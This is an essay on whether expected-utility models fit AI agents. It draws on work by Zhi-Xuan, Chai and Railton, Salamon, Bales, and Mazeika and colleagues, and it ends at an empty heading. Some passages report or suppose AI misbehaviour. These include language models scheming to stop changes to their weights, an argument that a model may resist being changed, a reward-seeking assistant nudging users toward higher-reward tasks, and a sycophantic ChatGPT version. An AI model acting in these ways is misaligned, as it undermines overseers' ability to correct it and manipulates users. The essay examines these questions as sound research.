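Christine Korsgaard holds that acting means governing oneself by principles, and that a person can step back from any desire and ask whether to act on it. In one of her examples, Howard is in his thirties and needs a course of injections now to live past fifty, but he refuses them because needles horrify him. Someone who reads Howard's preferences from his choices must say that he cares more about avoiding needles than about the extra years, and so has made no mistake. Korsgaard can say that if Howard has made a long life his end, he has committed himself to the means, and he fails to follow his own principle when he gives way to his fear.

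The two accounts predict different responses when a nurse tells Howard that he is being unreasonable. If he simply has a stronger desire to avoid needles, he will thank her and go home. If he is failing to live up to a principle, he may agree with her and ask her to numb his arm. A Humean could explain this too, but only by looking beyond the choice itself and saying that Howard wants the injections when he is calm and stops wanting them when he sees the needle.

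### Preferentism

Many AI researchers put preferences at the centre of their work, an approach that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call "preferentist". They describe it by four theses:

1. People act roughly as if they were maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
2. To be rational is to maximise expected utility, and researchers should design and analyse AI systems by this standard.
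3. An AI system is aligned with one person if it acts to satisfy her preferences as fully as possible.
4. An AI system is aligned with many people if it acts to satisfy their combined preferences as fully as possible.

The theses don't form a single theory, but most approaches to alignment assume at least two of them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that preferences are "thin", meaning that they rank one option above another without recording why. Concepts such as honesty, helpfulness and beauty are "thick", because they both describe and evaluate a thing. In their view, people construct preferences from judgements that use thick concepts, so preferences are not the most basic facts about what people care about.

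One common method of inferring preferences shows what can go wrong when the reasons are missing. It allows for human error by assuming that people choose better options more often, but not always:

P(c) ∝ exp(β · EU(c)),

where P(c) is the probability of choosing option *c* and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Consider an editor who tells authors about serious flaws in 70% of the manuscripts that have them. If β = 1, the method fits her behaviour by giving honesty 0.85 more utility than silence, and it predicts a 70% chance that she will tell the next author. But perhaps she tells authors whenever they still have time to fix the flaw, and 70% of them did. The chance for the next author is then either 100% or zero. A modeller could add the deadline to the utility function, but would first have to discover that it mattered, by asking her or by comparing the cases.

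Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think that developers misdescribe their own methods. The people who rate a language model's replies during training usually judge how helpful or truthful a reply is, rather than saying what they would like for themselves. Their ratings are evidence of what makes a good assistant. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend that developers explicitly aim for this, so that each system follows the norms appropriate to its role.

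### Helpfulness against honesty

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling human decisions in three stages. A person evaluates the options by several distinct standards, commensurates the results by working out how they compare in the present context, and then decides. The second stage may leave some options unranked. They offer this as a description of people, not a design for AI, but we can use it to analyze an AI assistant's decision.

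A novelist has an hour left to enter a competition. She asks an assistant to check her manuscript and tell her whether it is any good. The assistant finds some spelling mistakes and a serious hole in the plot, which she has no time to repair. It might evaluate its possible replies like this:

| | Helpfulness | Honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the spelling and call the novel excellent | 8 | 1 |
| Correct the spelling and say nothing about the plot | 7 | 5 |
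| Correct the spelling and point out the hole | 4 | 9 |

Assigning these scores already takes some reasoning. To judge helpfulness, the assistant has to estimate what the novelist is trying to do and whether each reply would help her do it. If the competition closed in a month, pointing out the hole might score 9 for helpfulness as well as honesty, and the two would not conflict.

The assistant could then put the scores on a common scale by giving each standard a fixed weight. If helpfulness has less than about 57% of the weight (4/7), the assistant points out the hole. If helpfulness has between 57% and 80%, it says nothing about the plot, and if helpfulness has more, it flatters her. Other procedures don't use weights. If honesty has absolute priority, the assistant points out the hole. If the assistant picks the most helpful reply that scores at least 5 for honesty, it says nothing about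 the plot.

The assistant might also be unable to rank the last two replies. It would still have to do something, and it could let the novelist choose by asking whether she wants to hear about problems she can't fix in time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a good assistant should recognise hard choices and help people make them, without pretending to know which option is best.

### Writing reasons into the utility function

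A defender of the expected-utility model can accept all of this and include it in the utility function. If the assistant's utility is 0.6 times its helpfulness plus 0.4 times its honesty, the replies score 5.2, 6.2 and 6.0, so the assistant says nothing about the plot. In the earlier examples, we can likewise include the effort of rethinking in the driver's utilities, and count missing a funeral for money as a different outcome from simply missing it. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* argues that even Sen's broad view of rationality can accommodate maximisation, if we define maximisation suitably.

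An expected-utility model can represent any set of verdicts that obeys the axioms, and almost any verdicts can be made to fit if outcomes can be freely redescribed. But the model doesn't cover an assistant that leaves some responses unranked, which violates completeness, or one that would never risk a lie for any amount of helpfulness, which violates continuity.

However, a function that reproduces an agent's verdicts need not reproduce the reasoning behind them. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object that preferences record the result of reasoning about values but leave out the reasoning. For example, someone might value honesty because it makes trust possible. They allow that a utility function could encode such connections, but only with "impractically large state spaces", so they consider the method unworkable rather than impossible. A defender can answer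 that nobody needs the connections if the verdicts are right. That is true as long as the agent keeps facing the kinds of choice from which we inferred its verdicts.

### New cases

Two assistants might always have given the same honest answers for different reasons. One is honest because people who trust it give it more work, and the other because it thinks a lie wrongs the person who hears it. Suppose a user who is about to permanently close her account asks each of them whether her novel is any good, and nobody else will ever see the answer. The first assistant no longer has a reason to be honest, but the second has the same reason as before.

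The expected-utility model handles this contrast well because it is a difference between means and ends. The first assistant wants trust and uses honesty to get it, while the second wants honesty itself. The model will predict both correctly if we give it the right utility function for each, but we can't determine from the assistants' past answers which function belongs to which.

A utility function is less helpful when a new case raises a question about what a value means. Suppose a user wants a resignation letter that warmly thanks a boss she hates. An assistant may put a high weight on honesty and still have to work out whether the letter counts as a lie. The answer depends on how the assistant applies the concept of honesty, and changing the weight won't supply it.

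Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe another way in which the right verdicts can come with the wrong behaviour. Developers might give an assistant a separate reward for each context, R(s, c), where *s* is the state and *c* is the task that the user has set. Within every task, the assistant does just what a good assistant would do. But if it cares about its total reward,

R(s₁, c₁) + R(s₂, c₂) + …,

and proofreading earns 9 points while criticism earns 4, it has a reason to persuade novelists to ask for proofreading. An assistant that followed the norms of its role for their own sake would have no such reason. We could not distinguish the two by watching how they carry out tasks that someone else has chosen.

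Chai and Railton (2025) face the same question about motives in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper updated in 2026. They want AI agents to control themselves by ethical and epistemic principles, and they ask why an agent would adopt such principles. They answer that AI agents, like people, need security and resources to pursue their goals, and can get these more reliably in a society whose members restrain themselves and cooperate. This argument is instrumental, so a Humean could accept it, but it has the same weakness as the case of the assistant that is honest for the sake of trust, because an agent powerful enough to take what it needs would no longer benefit from restraint. Chai and Railton reply that other AI agents would have as much reason as people to stop such an agent from emerging. Their answer therefore requires that no agent becomes too strong for the others to resist.

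### Changing ends and answering criticism

Chai and Railton observe that people revise their final goals as well as their plans. For now, most AI agents get their goals from the people who operate them and can choose only sub-goals. Chai and Railton see nothing in the idea of agency that requires this to continue, and they argue that an agent with fixed responses adapts less well when its circumstances change.

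Edelman and colleagues want models of value that distinguish a person who reconsiders what is important and endorses the result on reflection from one whose values drift because of pressure or manipulation. Preferences alone show only that A used to rank above B and now ranks below it. The distinction matters for forecasting because an agent that reconsidered for a reason is likely to change its other judgements to match, while one that gave in to pressure may change back when the pressure stops.

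An agent that maximises expected utility can also want to revise and improve its ends. A commenter on *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options* recalls that the philosopher Nick Bostrom allows for this in his book *Superintelligence*. For example, an agent whose final goal is to be motivated by compassion instead of comfort would have a reason to change its other goals. But if the utility function only rewards having the ends that careful reflection supports, we can't predict the agent's future goals without a theory of how it reflects.

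We could test whether an assistant's values respond to reasons by criticising its decisions. Suppose it has kept quiet about a hole in a novelist's plot. One user might argue that the novelist asked for its opinion and was entitled to the truth. Another might argue, at equal length and just as insistently, that honesty is bad because the word has seven letters. If the assistant changes its policy only after the first argument, it is showing some sensitivity to reasons, but if it changes after both, it is giving in to pressure. Chai and Railton mention a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew because a change meant to make it more agreeable had made it sycophantic.

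A Humean could still explain this change by saying that the assistant kept the same values throughout and learned from the first argument that its silence would hurt the novelist. To rule out this explanation, the critic would need an argument that gives no new information about consequences, such as that the assistant had told another novelist the truth in the same circumstances.

### Other forms a mind could take

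Chai and Railton describe agency as a profile of seven capacities, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree:

- representing its surroundings, its own state and the actions open to it
- having goals and directing its resources towards them
- assigning expected values to possible actions
- choosing actions by expected value "or other criteria"
- planning and monitoring itself over time
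- learning from the difference between what it expected and what happened
- doing all this without outside control

A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and checks for dust has a low profile of this kind. More sophisticated agents can also reflect on themselves and regulate their behaviour by norms. An expected-utility maximiser has the third capacity in perfect form, but the list doesn't imply that agents become more like such a maximiser as their other capacities grow.

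*Is “VNM-agent” one of several options*, by the AI safety researcher Anna Salamon, discusses the "VNM-agent", an expected-utility maximiser with a fixed utility function, named after von Neumann and Morgenstern. Language models sometimes behave like one, for example by scheming to prevent changes to their weights. Salamon wonders whether any sufficiently intelligent mind would come to do so, or whether the models are imitating human predictions about AI. They may also be developing into something else that resembles a VNM-agent only in places, as a sphere looks flat from close up.

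She guesses that several simple mathematical patterns for a mind could each reinforce themselves for a while. People who admire expected-utility reasoning practise it and get better at it, and people who believed in another pattern might get better at that. She doesn't claim to know this, and says that as proof she would want someone to demonstrate another stable pattern.

Salamon offers an economy as a possible example, using an idea from Scott Garrabrant. Suppose Ruth has $100 and wants a field to become a park, while Sam has $90 and wants it to become a car park. The field goes to the highest bidder, so it becomes a park. But suppose there is a chance of a flood, and Ruth spends $30 on insurance. If no flood comes, she has only $70 to bid and the field becomes a car park. The possibility of a flood has reversed what the economy "prefers" when no flood comes, which violates independence.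 Yet economies grow more powerful over time. Salamon admits that she has no mathematical account of how an economy protects itself against invaders or thieves, but says she also has none of how a VNM-agent would stop new goals from taking over parts of its mind.

In the discussion, Steven Byrnes argues that it is more useful to ask how much a system cares about the future. A language model trained to be helpful and honest may also want to *remain* so, and that alone gives it a reason to resist changes unless something else it cares about matters more. But he doubts that concern for the future would eventually crowd out concern for acting virtuously or following norms, because a mind that cares about such things now has a reason not to change itself into one that doesn't.

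Byrnes worries more about competition because, other things being equal, agents that care only about the distant future will have more influence on it than agents that also care about how they behave. Salamon replies that they might exert that influence by creating agents unlike themselves. For example, a mind whose only goal was to explore one branch of mathematics might need results from many other branches. Since supervision takes resources, it might do best to create researchers who love mathematics in general and let them work unsupervised. She also warns that if minds can settle into other stable forms, minds of those kinds might be just as deadly to people once they become powerful enough.

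## How the idealisation is defended

People who use the expected-utility model for AI rarely claim that a real machine will fit it exactly. Some defend it because they think it predicts well, and others because it describes how an ideal agent would choose. Some argue that training and competition push AI systems towards it, and others that it is one useful tool among several. These defences support different conclusions, and someone can accept one while rejecting the rest.

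### Judging the model by its predictions

In a 1953 essay, the economist Milton Friedman argued that we should judge a theory by whether its predictions come true, even if its assumptions are false. An expert billiard player shoots as if he were solving equations for the paths of the balls. He doesn't solve them, but someone who did could predict his shots, because he wouldn't be an expert if his shots often differed from the solutions. Bales takes a similar view of AI systems. He thinks that if we only want to predict a system, it doesn't matter whether it calculates expected utilities or just behaves as though it did.

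This defence is only as good as the record of successful predictions. Psychologists have such a record for parts of human thought. They use a method called rational analysis, proposed by John Anderson in 1990, in which they work out the best way to perform a mental task and then check whether people perform it that way. Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014) write in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations* that the method predicts behaviour well in tasks as different as recognising words and sorting things into categories. The record is more mixed when people choose between gambles, as the Allais choices show.

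Researchers can check whether a language model picks the lottery that a fitted utility function predicts, but they cannot yet check what a system far more capable than people would do if it controlled its own training. Accurate predictions about familiar choices are weak evidence that predictions about unfamiliar ones will be accurate.

### The cost of finding the best option

Another reason to expect the as-if description to fail somewhere is that the number of possible plans can grow too quickly for an agent to check them all. Suppose an AI system chooses which of 40 projects a company will carry out this year, and the value of each project depends on which others go ahead. There are 2⁴⁰ possible plans, or about a trillion. A computer that checked a billion plans a second would need about 18 minutes for 40 projects and 36 years for 60.

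Better methods can often avoid checking every plan. But problems of this kind are "NP-hard", which means that, if a widely held conjecture is true, no method can solve every case in a time that stays manageable as the problem grows. Van Rooij and colleagues point out that many calculations in rational analysis are also NP-hard.

The psychologists Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford replied that birds fly without knowing any aerodynamics, so people might behave optimally without calculating how. Van Rooij and colleagues answered that the mathematical result covers any known physical process that turns situations into best choices, whether or not it resembles a calculation. Evolution or training might store the answers in advance, but only for situations that have come up before, and people constantly face new ones. If an agent instead uses a quick rule of thumb, we should predict its behaviour from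 that rule wherever it disagrees with the ideal calculation.

Bales is less troubled by this, because an agent can make the calculation easier by describing its options more coarsely. If our planning system sorts its 60 projects into ten groups and accepts or rejects each group as a whole, it has only 1,024 plans to check, though it can no longer fund part of a group. He also thinks that some fast methods might come close to maximising expected utility. Van Rooij and colleagues agree that this is possible in some cases, but for many problems about probability, guaranteeing a nearly correct answer is as hard as finding the exact one. They think anyone who says that an agent approximates the ideal has to show that its problem is one of the exceptions.

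Their own solution is to limit the situations the model covers. Birds fly well in ordinary weather but not in violent storms. Likewise, our planning system might always find the best plan when the 60 projects fall into 20 independent groups of three. Each group allows eight combinations, so the system has only 160 to check. As long as the company's projects divide this way, nobody could distinguish the system from a perfect maximiser. But if the general problem is NP-hard and the system is fast, its choices must differ from the maximiser's in infinitely many other cases. Even a perfect record on ordinary projects would not show that the model still works when the projects no longer divide into small independent groups.

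### Getting closer to an ideal

Someone who uses the model as a standard of rationality can accept that real agents fall short of it and still hold that better agents come closer. Using the model to forecast how AI systems will behave also requires assuming that more capable systems will be more coherent, which researchers have begun to test. Even the claim that coming closer to the ideal makes an agent better needs some qualification.

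In their 1956 general theory of the "second best", the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that when one condition for the best result can't be met, meeting more of the others can leave us worse off. The same can happen with the axioms. Suppose a pizza diner prefers pineapple to mushroom and onion to pineapple, but has no preference between onion and mushroom. He keeps the slice he has unless he prefers the one on offer. He violates completeness and also transitivity, which would require him to like onion at least as much as mushroom. A trader can sell him pineapple for his mushroom slice and a cent, then swap the pineapple for onion, but he won't trade the onion for mushroom because he doesn't prefer mushroom.

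Suppose the diner decides to be more rational by forming a preference between onion and mushroom, and settles on mushroom. He now satisfies completeness and violates only transitivity, but the trader can take a cent from him every time they repeat the cycle of trades. If he had settled on onion, he would have satisfied both axioms and been safe from this.

The philosopher Julia Staffel has studied when approximating an ideal helps, focusing on degrees of belief, where the ideal is to obey the laws of probability. In *Unsettled Thoughts* (Staffel 2019), she argues that reducing incoherence makes beliefs more accurate, however the world turns out, if we measure the distance to coherence in a suitable way. According to Konek's *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, her result is that there is always *some* small step towards coherence that makes beliefs more accurate and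 reduces exposure to sure losses. He thinks her strategy needs only a small adjustment.

Suppose a woman knows that a coin is fair, but her degree of belief is 0.5 in heads and 0.6 in tails. These add up to 1.1, so they are incoherent. We can measure her error by giving the side that lands up a value of 1 and the other side 0, and adding the squares of the distances between her beliefs and these values:

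| Belief in heads, belief in tails | Error if heads | Error if tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.6 (original) | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| 0.45, 0.55 | 0.605 | 0.405 | 0.505 |
| 0.4, 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.52 |

She can make her beliefs coherent by lowering both by 0.05 or by lowering only her belief in heads. Lowering both reduces her error whichever way the coin lands. Lowering only her belief in heads increases her average error, because that belief already matched the coin's real chance of landing heads and her belief in tails was too high.

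Daoust raises a different problem in *The Comparison Problem for Approximating Epistemic Ideals*. Many people judge that a woman called Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. People who learn that they make this mistake might sensibly ask others to check their reasoning about probabilities. An ideal agent can't have this reason to ask, because it never makes the mistake. Daoust concludes that we can't measure how far these people are from the ideal, because no ideal agent could be in their position. An AI system that knows it sometimes miscalculates could have a similar reason to let someone check a plan that an ideal agent would carry out unchecked.

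The normative defence supports designers in using expected-utility theory to judge a system's finished choices. It doesn't show that fixing one violation of the theory will improve a system that still has others, or that the system should imitate an ideal agent step by step.

### Pressure from training and competition

In Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, Yudkowsky argues that whatever makes an AI system capable will also tend to remove axiom violations that waste resources. This doesn't require the system to care about rationality. An agent that drives in circles, like the one in Omohundro's example, might notice the waste and stop. If it doesn't, its programmers may object, or reinforcement learning may discourage the trips.

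His conclusion covers only large violations that people can predict in advance. Suppose a system assigns a theorem a 60% chance of being true. Later, someone asks it how likely it is that the theorem and a certain lemma are *both* true. The lemma suggests a way to prove the theorem, so the system answers 70%. Two claims can't be more likely together than either is alone, so an observer who compares the answers will see that they conflict. But to predict the conflict, she would have to know beforehand that the lemma helps. If she can work that out with little effort, a more capable system can too, and it can correct its first answer.

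Yudkowsky acknowledges several gaps in the argument. Some violations of coherence might be too harmless to be worth even a little computing power to fix. Developers might also build a powerful system by running fixed algorithms on a huge amount of hardware, and stop it from changing itself or building successors. On Arbital, he therefore advises against any method of building AI that would fail catastrophically if advanced systems turned out not to be coherent.

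He also says the argument needs a final step, from being unable to predict any particular violation to reasoning about the system as if it were coherent. This step seems reasonable for a best guess but not for a confident forecast, because the system may still depart from the model in ways we can't predict. Similarly, a weather forecaster who doesn't know whether tomorrow will be warmer or colder than usual may predict the usual temperature, but she shouldn't be sure of it.

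Grace defends the weaker claim that there is a *force* towards coherence. Her example is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. The assistant upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than he had for $5. If the assistant wants him to have both money and a good membership, but weighs them differently in each decision, it has a reason to make its weights consistent. Its makers also have a reason to fix it, and assistants that don't waste money have an advantage over it.

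Grace also expects such corrections to make systems pursue roughly what they already wanted, with less waste. If a creature sometimes values a red ball at ten blue balls and sometimes at fifteen, it will probably end up valuing one at about twelve. It probably won't acquire a taste for some elaborate sequence of red and blue balls, although that would be just as coherent. On this view, the twitching robot is an unlikely result, although it is consistent with the axioms.

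Grace doesn't know how strong the pressure towards coherence is. Humans still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, though engineers can sometimes quickly achieve what evolution never did. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) likewise concludes that there is some pressure, but no guarantee that advanced systems will be coherent.

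### Whether full coherence is worth its cost

The second premise of the coherence argument is that AI systems will be immune to exploitation. Bales doubts that competitive pressure will make them so. Companies face fierce competition, yet many boards still decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. Democracies also compete with other states, but successive governments may prefer X to Y, then Y to Z, then Z to X. These institutions survive, presumably because the inconsistencies do them little harm or because voting has advantages that outweigh the harm.

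The benefits of immunity to exploitation depend on whether anyone will exploit the system. An exploiter has to know about the flaw in the system's preferences, want to take advantage of it, and be able to make the right offers. If an AI system has cyclic preferences about a rare mineral, only someone with access to the mineral can profit from them. Chance events might also lead a system round a cycle, but Bales thinks that avoiding such losses requires only a limited kind of immunity.

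Satisfying the axioms also gives no protection against most of the ways people take advantage of each other. A fraudster can feed false information to someone whose preferences are perfectly consistent, and an investor can profit from knowing the stock market better than that person does. Developers with a limited budget might therefore protect a trading system better by teaching it more about finance than by removing every inconsistency from its preferences.

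A defender could reply that AI systems are easier to exploit than people. As Bales acknowledges, an adversary might get hold of a system's source code and search it for flaws. A company that sells access to a model also lets millions of strangers try offers on it. This strengthens the case for removing flaws that outsiders could exploit, but not for removing every flaw.

The most surprising drawback Bales identifies arises when an AI system designs its own successor. Suppose the system has the original pizza diner's preferences, preferring onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. To make its successor's preferences transitive, it has to drop or reverse one of these. If the successor prefers onion to mushroom, it will pay a cent to exchange mushroom for onion. But the first system prefers mushroom to onion, so by its preferences the successor is paying to make things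 worse.

This assumes that the system cares about which pizza there is, regardless of who chooses it. Even then, leaving the cycle in place also has a cost, because a trader could take a cent from the successor on every round. The original system may do better to accept one reversed preference if the successor will often meet such a trader, but it has little reason to if the successor will hardly ever meet one.

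Bales concludes that the disadvantages of full immunity to exploitation probably outweigh the benefits. He makes the weaker claim that AI systems will be pushed towards behaving like expected-utility maximisers, especially in situations that they meet often or where exploitation is a serious risk. This is enough to predict that an AI trader will rarely buy back at a loss what it has just sold, since training would expose that mistake many times. It gives much less support to predictions about what a system will do when it first has the chance to do something drastic, because nothing has yet corrected its choices in that situation.

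### Using more than one model

Bales would use other models alongside expected-utility theory, including one from cognitive science in which the mind constantly tries to predict what it will perceive.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, an introduction for mathematicians, compares a version of that model with the utility maximiser. He calls its agent an "active predictor". Its goal is a probability distribution *g* over the observations it would like to receive, and it acts to make them come true. For example, a creature that strongly "expects" a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising and puts on a coat. For a single step, the agent gives each policy the score

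expected value of −log g(x) − information that *x* provides about the hidden state of the world,

where *x* is the next observation, and it looks for a policy with a low score. If we drop the second part, this is the same as maximising expected utility with u = log g(x).

Suppose a robot has to spend one night in one of two rooms, and it gives warmth a probability of 2/3 in *g* and cold 1/3. The first room is certain to be warm. The second has an untested heater with an even chance of working, so spending the night there would provide one bit of information, the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Using logarithms to base 2:

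| | Expected utility | Information | Active predictor's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm room | −0.58 | 0 | 0.58 |
| Untested room | −1.08 | 1 | 0.08 |

The utility maximiser chooses the warm room, and the active predictor chooses the untested room because that room has the lower score. The maximiser would give up warmth for information only if it could use the information later. We can therefore test which model fits a system better by seeing whether it gives up a little warmth for information it cannot use.

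The active predictor also needs less computing power to form its beliefs than an ideal reasoner, which updates its beliefs by considering every possible state of the world. Levine's active predictor considers only a family of simple beliefs and picks the one closest to the ideal answer, though the family may not include the right belief. Levine's versions of both models also assume that the agent never revises its account of how the world works, which he admits is somewhat unrealistic.

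If the expected-utility model and a model of imperfect reasoning both predict that a system will gather resources, the prediction probably doesn't depend on perfect reasoning. But both models describe a single agent with a fixed goal, so their agreement is no evidence that AI systems will be like that. The defence that the expected-utility model is useful justifies asking what a maximiser would do and comparing the answer with other models' predictions, but not treating the answer as a forecast.

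### Removing an idealisation

A modeller who drops an idealisation has to replace it with something else. For models that require too much computation, Van Rooij and colleagues suggest first specifying limits on the situations the agent normally faces, then checking whether an agent could find the best choice within those limits in a reasonable time. If no plausible limits make this possible, the modeller has to revise the assumptions about the agent's goals or surroundings.

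Another approach is to limit the agent's search. Suppose our planning system starts from last year's plan for the 60 projects and considers changing up to three decisions at a time. It checks 36,050 alternatives in each round, compared with about a billion billion for the ideal maximiser. It adopts the best one and repeats until no such change improves the plan.

Some forecasts still hold after this change. If a new project is clearly better than an old one, the system will replace the old one, because that involves only two decisions. But suppose the company would make far more money by moving abroad, that the move requires changing ten decisions at once, and that changing only some of them would lose money. An ideal maximiser would move the company, but our system would never consider it.

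The same applies to a forecast that an AI system will carry out some elaborate and harmful plan. If the system can't search every possible plan, we can say only that it will carry out the best plan it *considers*, so we need to know which plans those are. Researchers could find out by giving the system problems whose best solutions are two, five or ten changes away from an obvious starting point, and then repeating the test with more computing time. If the extra time lets it find more distant solutions, then to forecast what a future system will do, we also need to estimate how much computing time it will have.

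## Whether more capable AI systems become more coherent

Omohundro and Yudkowsky expect AI systems to fit the expected-utility model better as they become more capable. Researchers can test this by comparing thousands of choices made by weaker and stronger language models. The answer depends on whether they look at a model's stated preferences, its work, or its mistakes.

### Fitting a utility function to forced choices

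The best-known evidence that capability brings coherence comes from language models' answers to simple questions. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, drawing the pairs from a list of 500 that ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers repeated most questions ten times and presented the options in both orders, so that a habit of answering "A" would not look like a preference for an outcome.

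Models don't always give the same answer twice, so the researchers fitted a random-utility model. It treats the utility of an outcome *x* as a fresh draw from a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and assumes that the language model picks whichever outcome gets the higher draw. The probability of picking *x* over *y* is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below *z*. For example, if a horse has a mean of 1, a kayak has a mean of 0 and both have a variance of 0.5, the model picks the horse Φ(1), or about 84%, of the time. The researchers chose the means and variances that best matched some of the answers, then checked how well these predicted the others.

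They measured capability by scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. More capable models did better on several measures:

- The fitted utilities predicted their remaining choices more accurately.
- Their preferences contained fewer cycles. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, while tossing a coin for each choice would produce cycles in 25%.
- The utility they gave to a lottery, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, was closer to the expected utility of its prizes. This also held when the question left the probabilities for the model to work out, as with the result of an election.
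- They valued intermediate states more as means to an end. This pattern disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely.
- In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, they more often named the option with the highest fitted utility. The largest models did so over 60% of the time.

The researchers could also predict the utilities from the models' internal activations, and these predictions were more accurate for larger models. This shows that the activations contain information about the utilities, but not that this information causes the models' choices.

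Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense". But they also found that more capable models have more similar utilities, and they suspect overlapping training data is the reason. A model that had learned how people usually rank outcomes could give very consistent answers without wanting any of those outcomes.

### Which axioms the method tests

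| Axiom | Treatment in *Utility Engineering* |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Mostly assumed, since the model must answer A or B |
| Transitivity | Tested by counting cycles |
| Independence | Partly tested by comparing lotteries with their prizes |
| Continuity | Assumed, since every outcome gets a finite average utility |

Mazeika and colleagues report that larger models have more complete preferences, but they measure this by how decisively a model chooses. A forced choice can't by itself reveal a preferential gap. When GPT-4o chose between a car and $3,000, it answered "A" whichever option was listed first, though it consistently took $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. The researchers concluded that it answers "A" to express indifference. As evidence, they showed that utilities fit many models' choices better when such answers count as an even split.

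GPT-4o would give the same answers if it had a preferential gap between the car and every amount from $2,000 to $8,000. The step from $3,000 to $10,000 is too big for the small-improvement test. If GPT-4o still answers "A" in both orders at $3,100 and $4,000, it probably has a gap.

A good fit doesn't rule out gaps either, because the random-utility model can represent a gap as high variance in an option's utility. Suppose an AI model chooses the car about half the time against either $3,000 or $4,000, but always prefers $4,000 to $3,000. No fixed utilities fit these choices, because the car would have to be worth the same as both amounts. The random-utility model can fit them closely if the car's utility has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the utilities of $3,000 and $4,000 have means of 0 and 0.2 and standard deviations of 0.05. The formula then predicts that the AI model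 takes $3,000 over the car 46% of the time, $4,000 over the car 54% of the time, and $4,000 over $3,000 99.8% of the time.

The result on lotteries is impressive because the two utility scales involved need not agree. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derive utilities from choices between lotteries, while the utilities tested here come from how often a model picks one certain outcome over another. However, the test averages errors over many lotteries, and the Allais choices can depend on small differences. A model with a small average error could still violate independence, so researchers would need to offer it pairs like Allais's to check.

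Later work also shows that a model's answer to a forced choice can mean little. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports near-perfect completeness for most of the models it tested, yet some of them favoured one of two identical portfolios because of its position or label. On a measure of whether models treated identical portfolios alike, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.836, the best of the base models, and Gemma 4 scored 0.000. The models did respect stochastic dominance, meaning that they favoured a lottery that offered at least as good a chance of reaching every level of winnings. But they violated the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that adding a third option leave the relative odds of choosing the first two unchanged. This condition is different from the independence axiom.

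### How far the answers depend on the question

A model with a stable ranking of outcomes should give much the same answers when the format of a question changes. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested this on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used 180 questions from international opinion surveys and either reversed the order of the possible answers or asked for a number instead of words. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the models' answers by more than 0.114, which was the standard deviation between countries in the human responses.

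They also asked the models to compare cover letters rewritten to express opposite cultural values. Asking for reasons before the rating had a large effect on some values (0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1 for long-term versus short-term thinking) and almost none on others (0.015 for attitudes to hierarchy).

In their last experiment, Khan and colleagues tested the claim in *Utility Engineering* that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. When they gave GPT-4o a four-point scale with no neutral answer, it again valued lives unequally. When they added a neutral midpoint, it chose "no preference" for every pair of the 11 countries.

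This is good evidence that GPT-4o has no firm ranking of lives by nationality that it states whenever asked. It is weaker evidence that GPT-4o values those lives equally, because the model may just have learned that "no preference" is the acceptable answer. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that a model may deny such a preference if asked outright. "No preference" could also mean indifference or a gap in the model's preferences. Researchers could distinguish these by offering 11 lives in one country against 10 in another. They could test whether the model is only giving the acceptable answer by having it divide a relief budget, without asking about its preferences.

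Mazeika and colleagues ran their own checks and found that GPT-4o's utilities stayed much the same across seven languages, with typing errors, with different labels for the options, and after long passages of computer code. In these checks the model still had to choose between two outcomes, whereas Khan and colleagues changed which answers were available. A ranking that stays the same across languages can still disappear when the model is allowed not to rank.

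Numerical judgements are harder to keep consistent than rankings. A model might estimate that someone would pay $20 more for hotel A than for B, $30 more for B than for C, and $90 more for A than for C. The ranking is consistent, but the last figure should be $50, the sum of the first two. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) had six models make numerical judgements of this kind about flights, apartments and hotels on a user's behalf. Even the best-fitting utility function left large, persistent inconsistencies. This limits what developers can build on a model's estimates. It doesn't contradict the finding that models rank outcomes consistently for themselves, because these judgements were about another person's preferences.

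Models also respond to the kind of context that affects shoppers. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), the average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium version of a product when the prompt suggested pleasure instead of practical use. Calling the purchase a special treat instead of a normal purchase raised the rate by 248%, and paying with a gift card instead of a checking account raised it by 36%. The effect of calling it a treat is not necessarily incoherent, since a treat may be a different outcome from a routine purchase. The gift card effect is harder to reconcile with coherent preferences if money on the card is as useful as money in the account.

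The evidence on stated choices therefore shows that more capable models answered one kind of forced choice more consistently, but not that a single utility function underlies a model's answers to every kind of question.

### Whether stated preferences guide action

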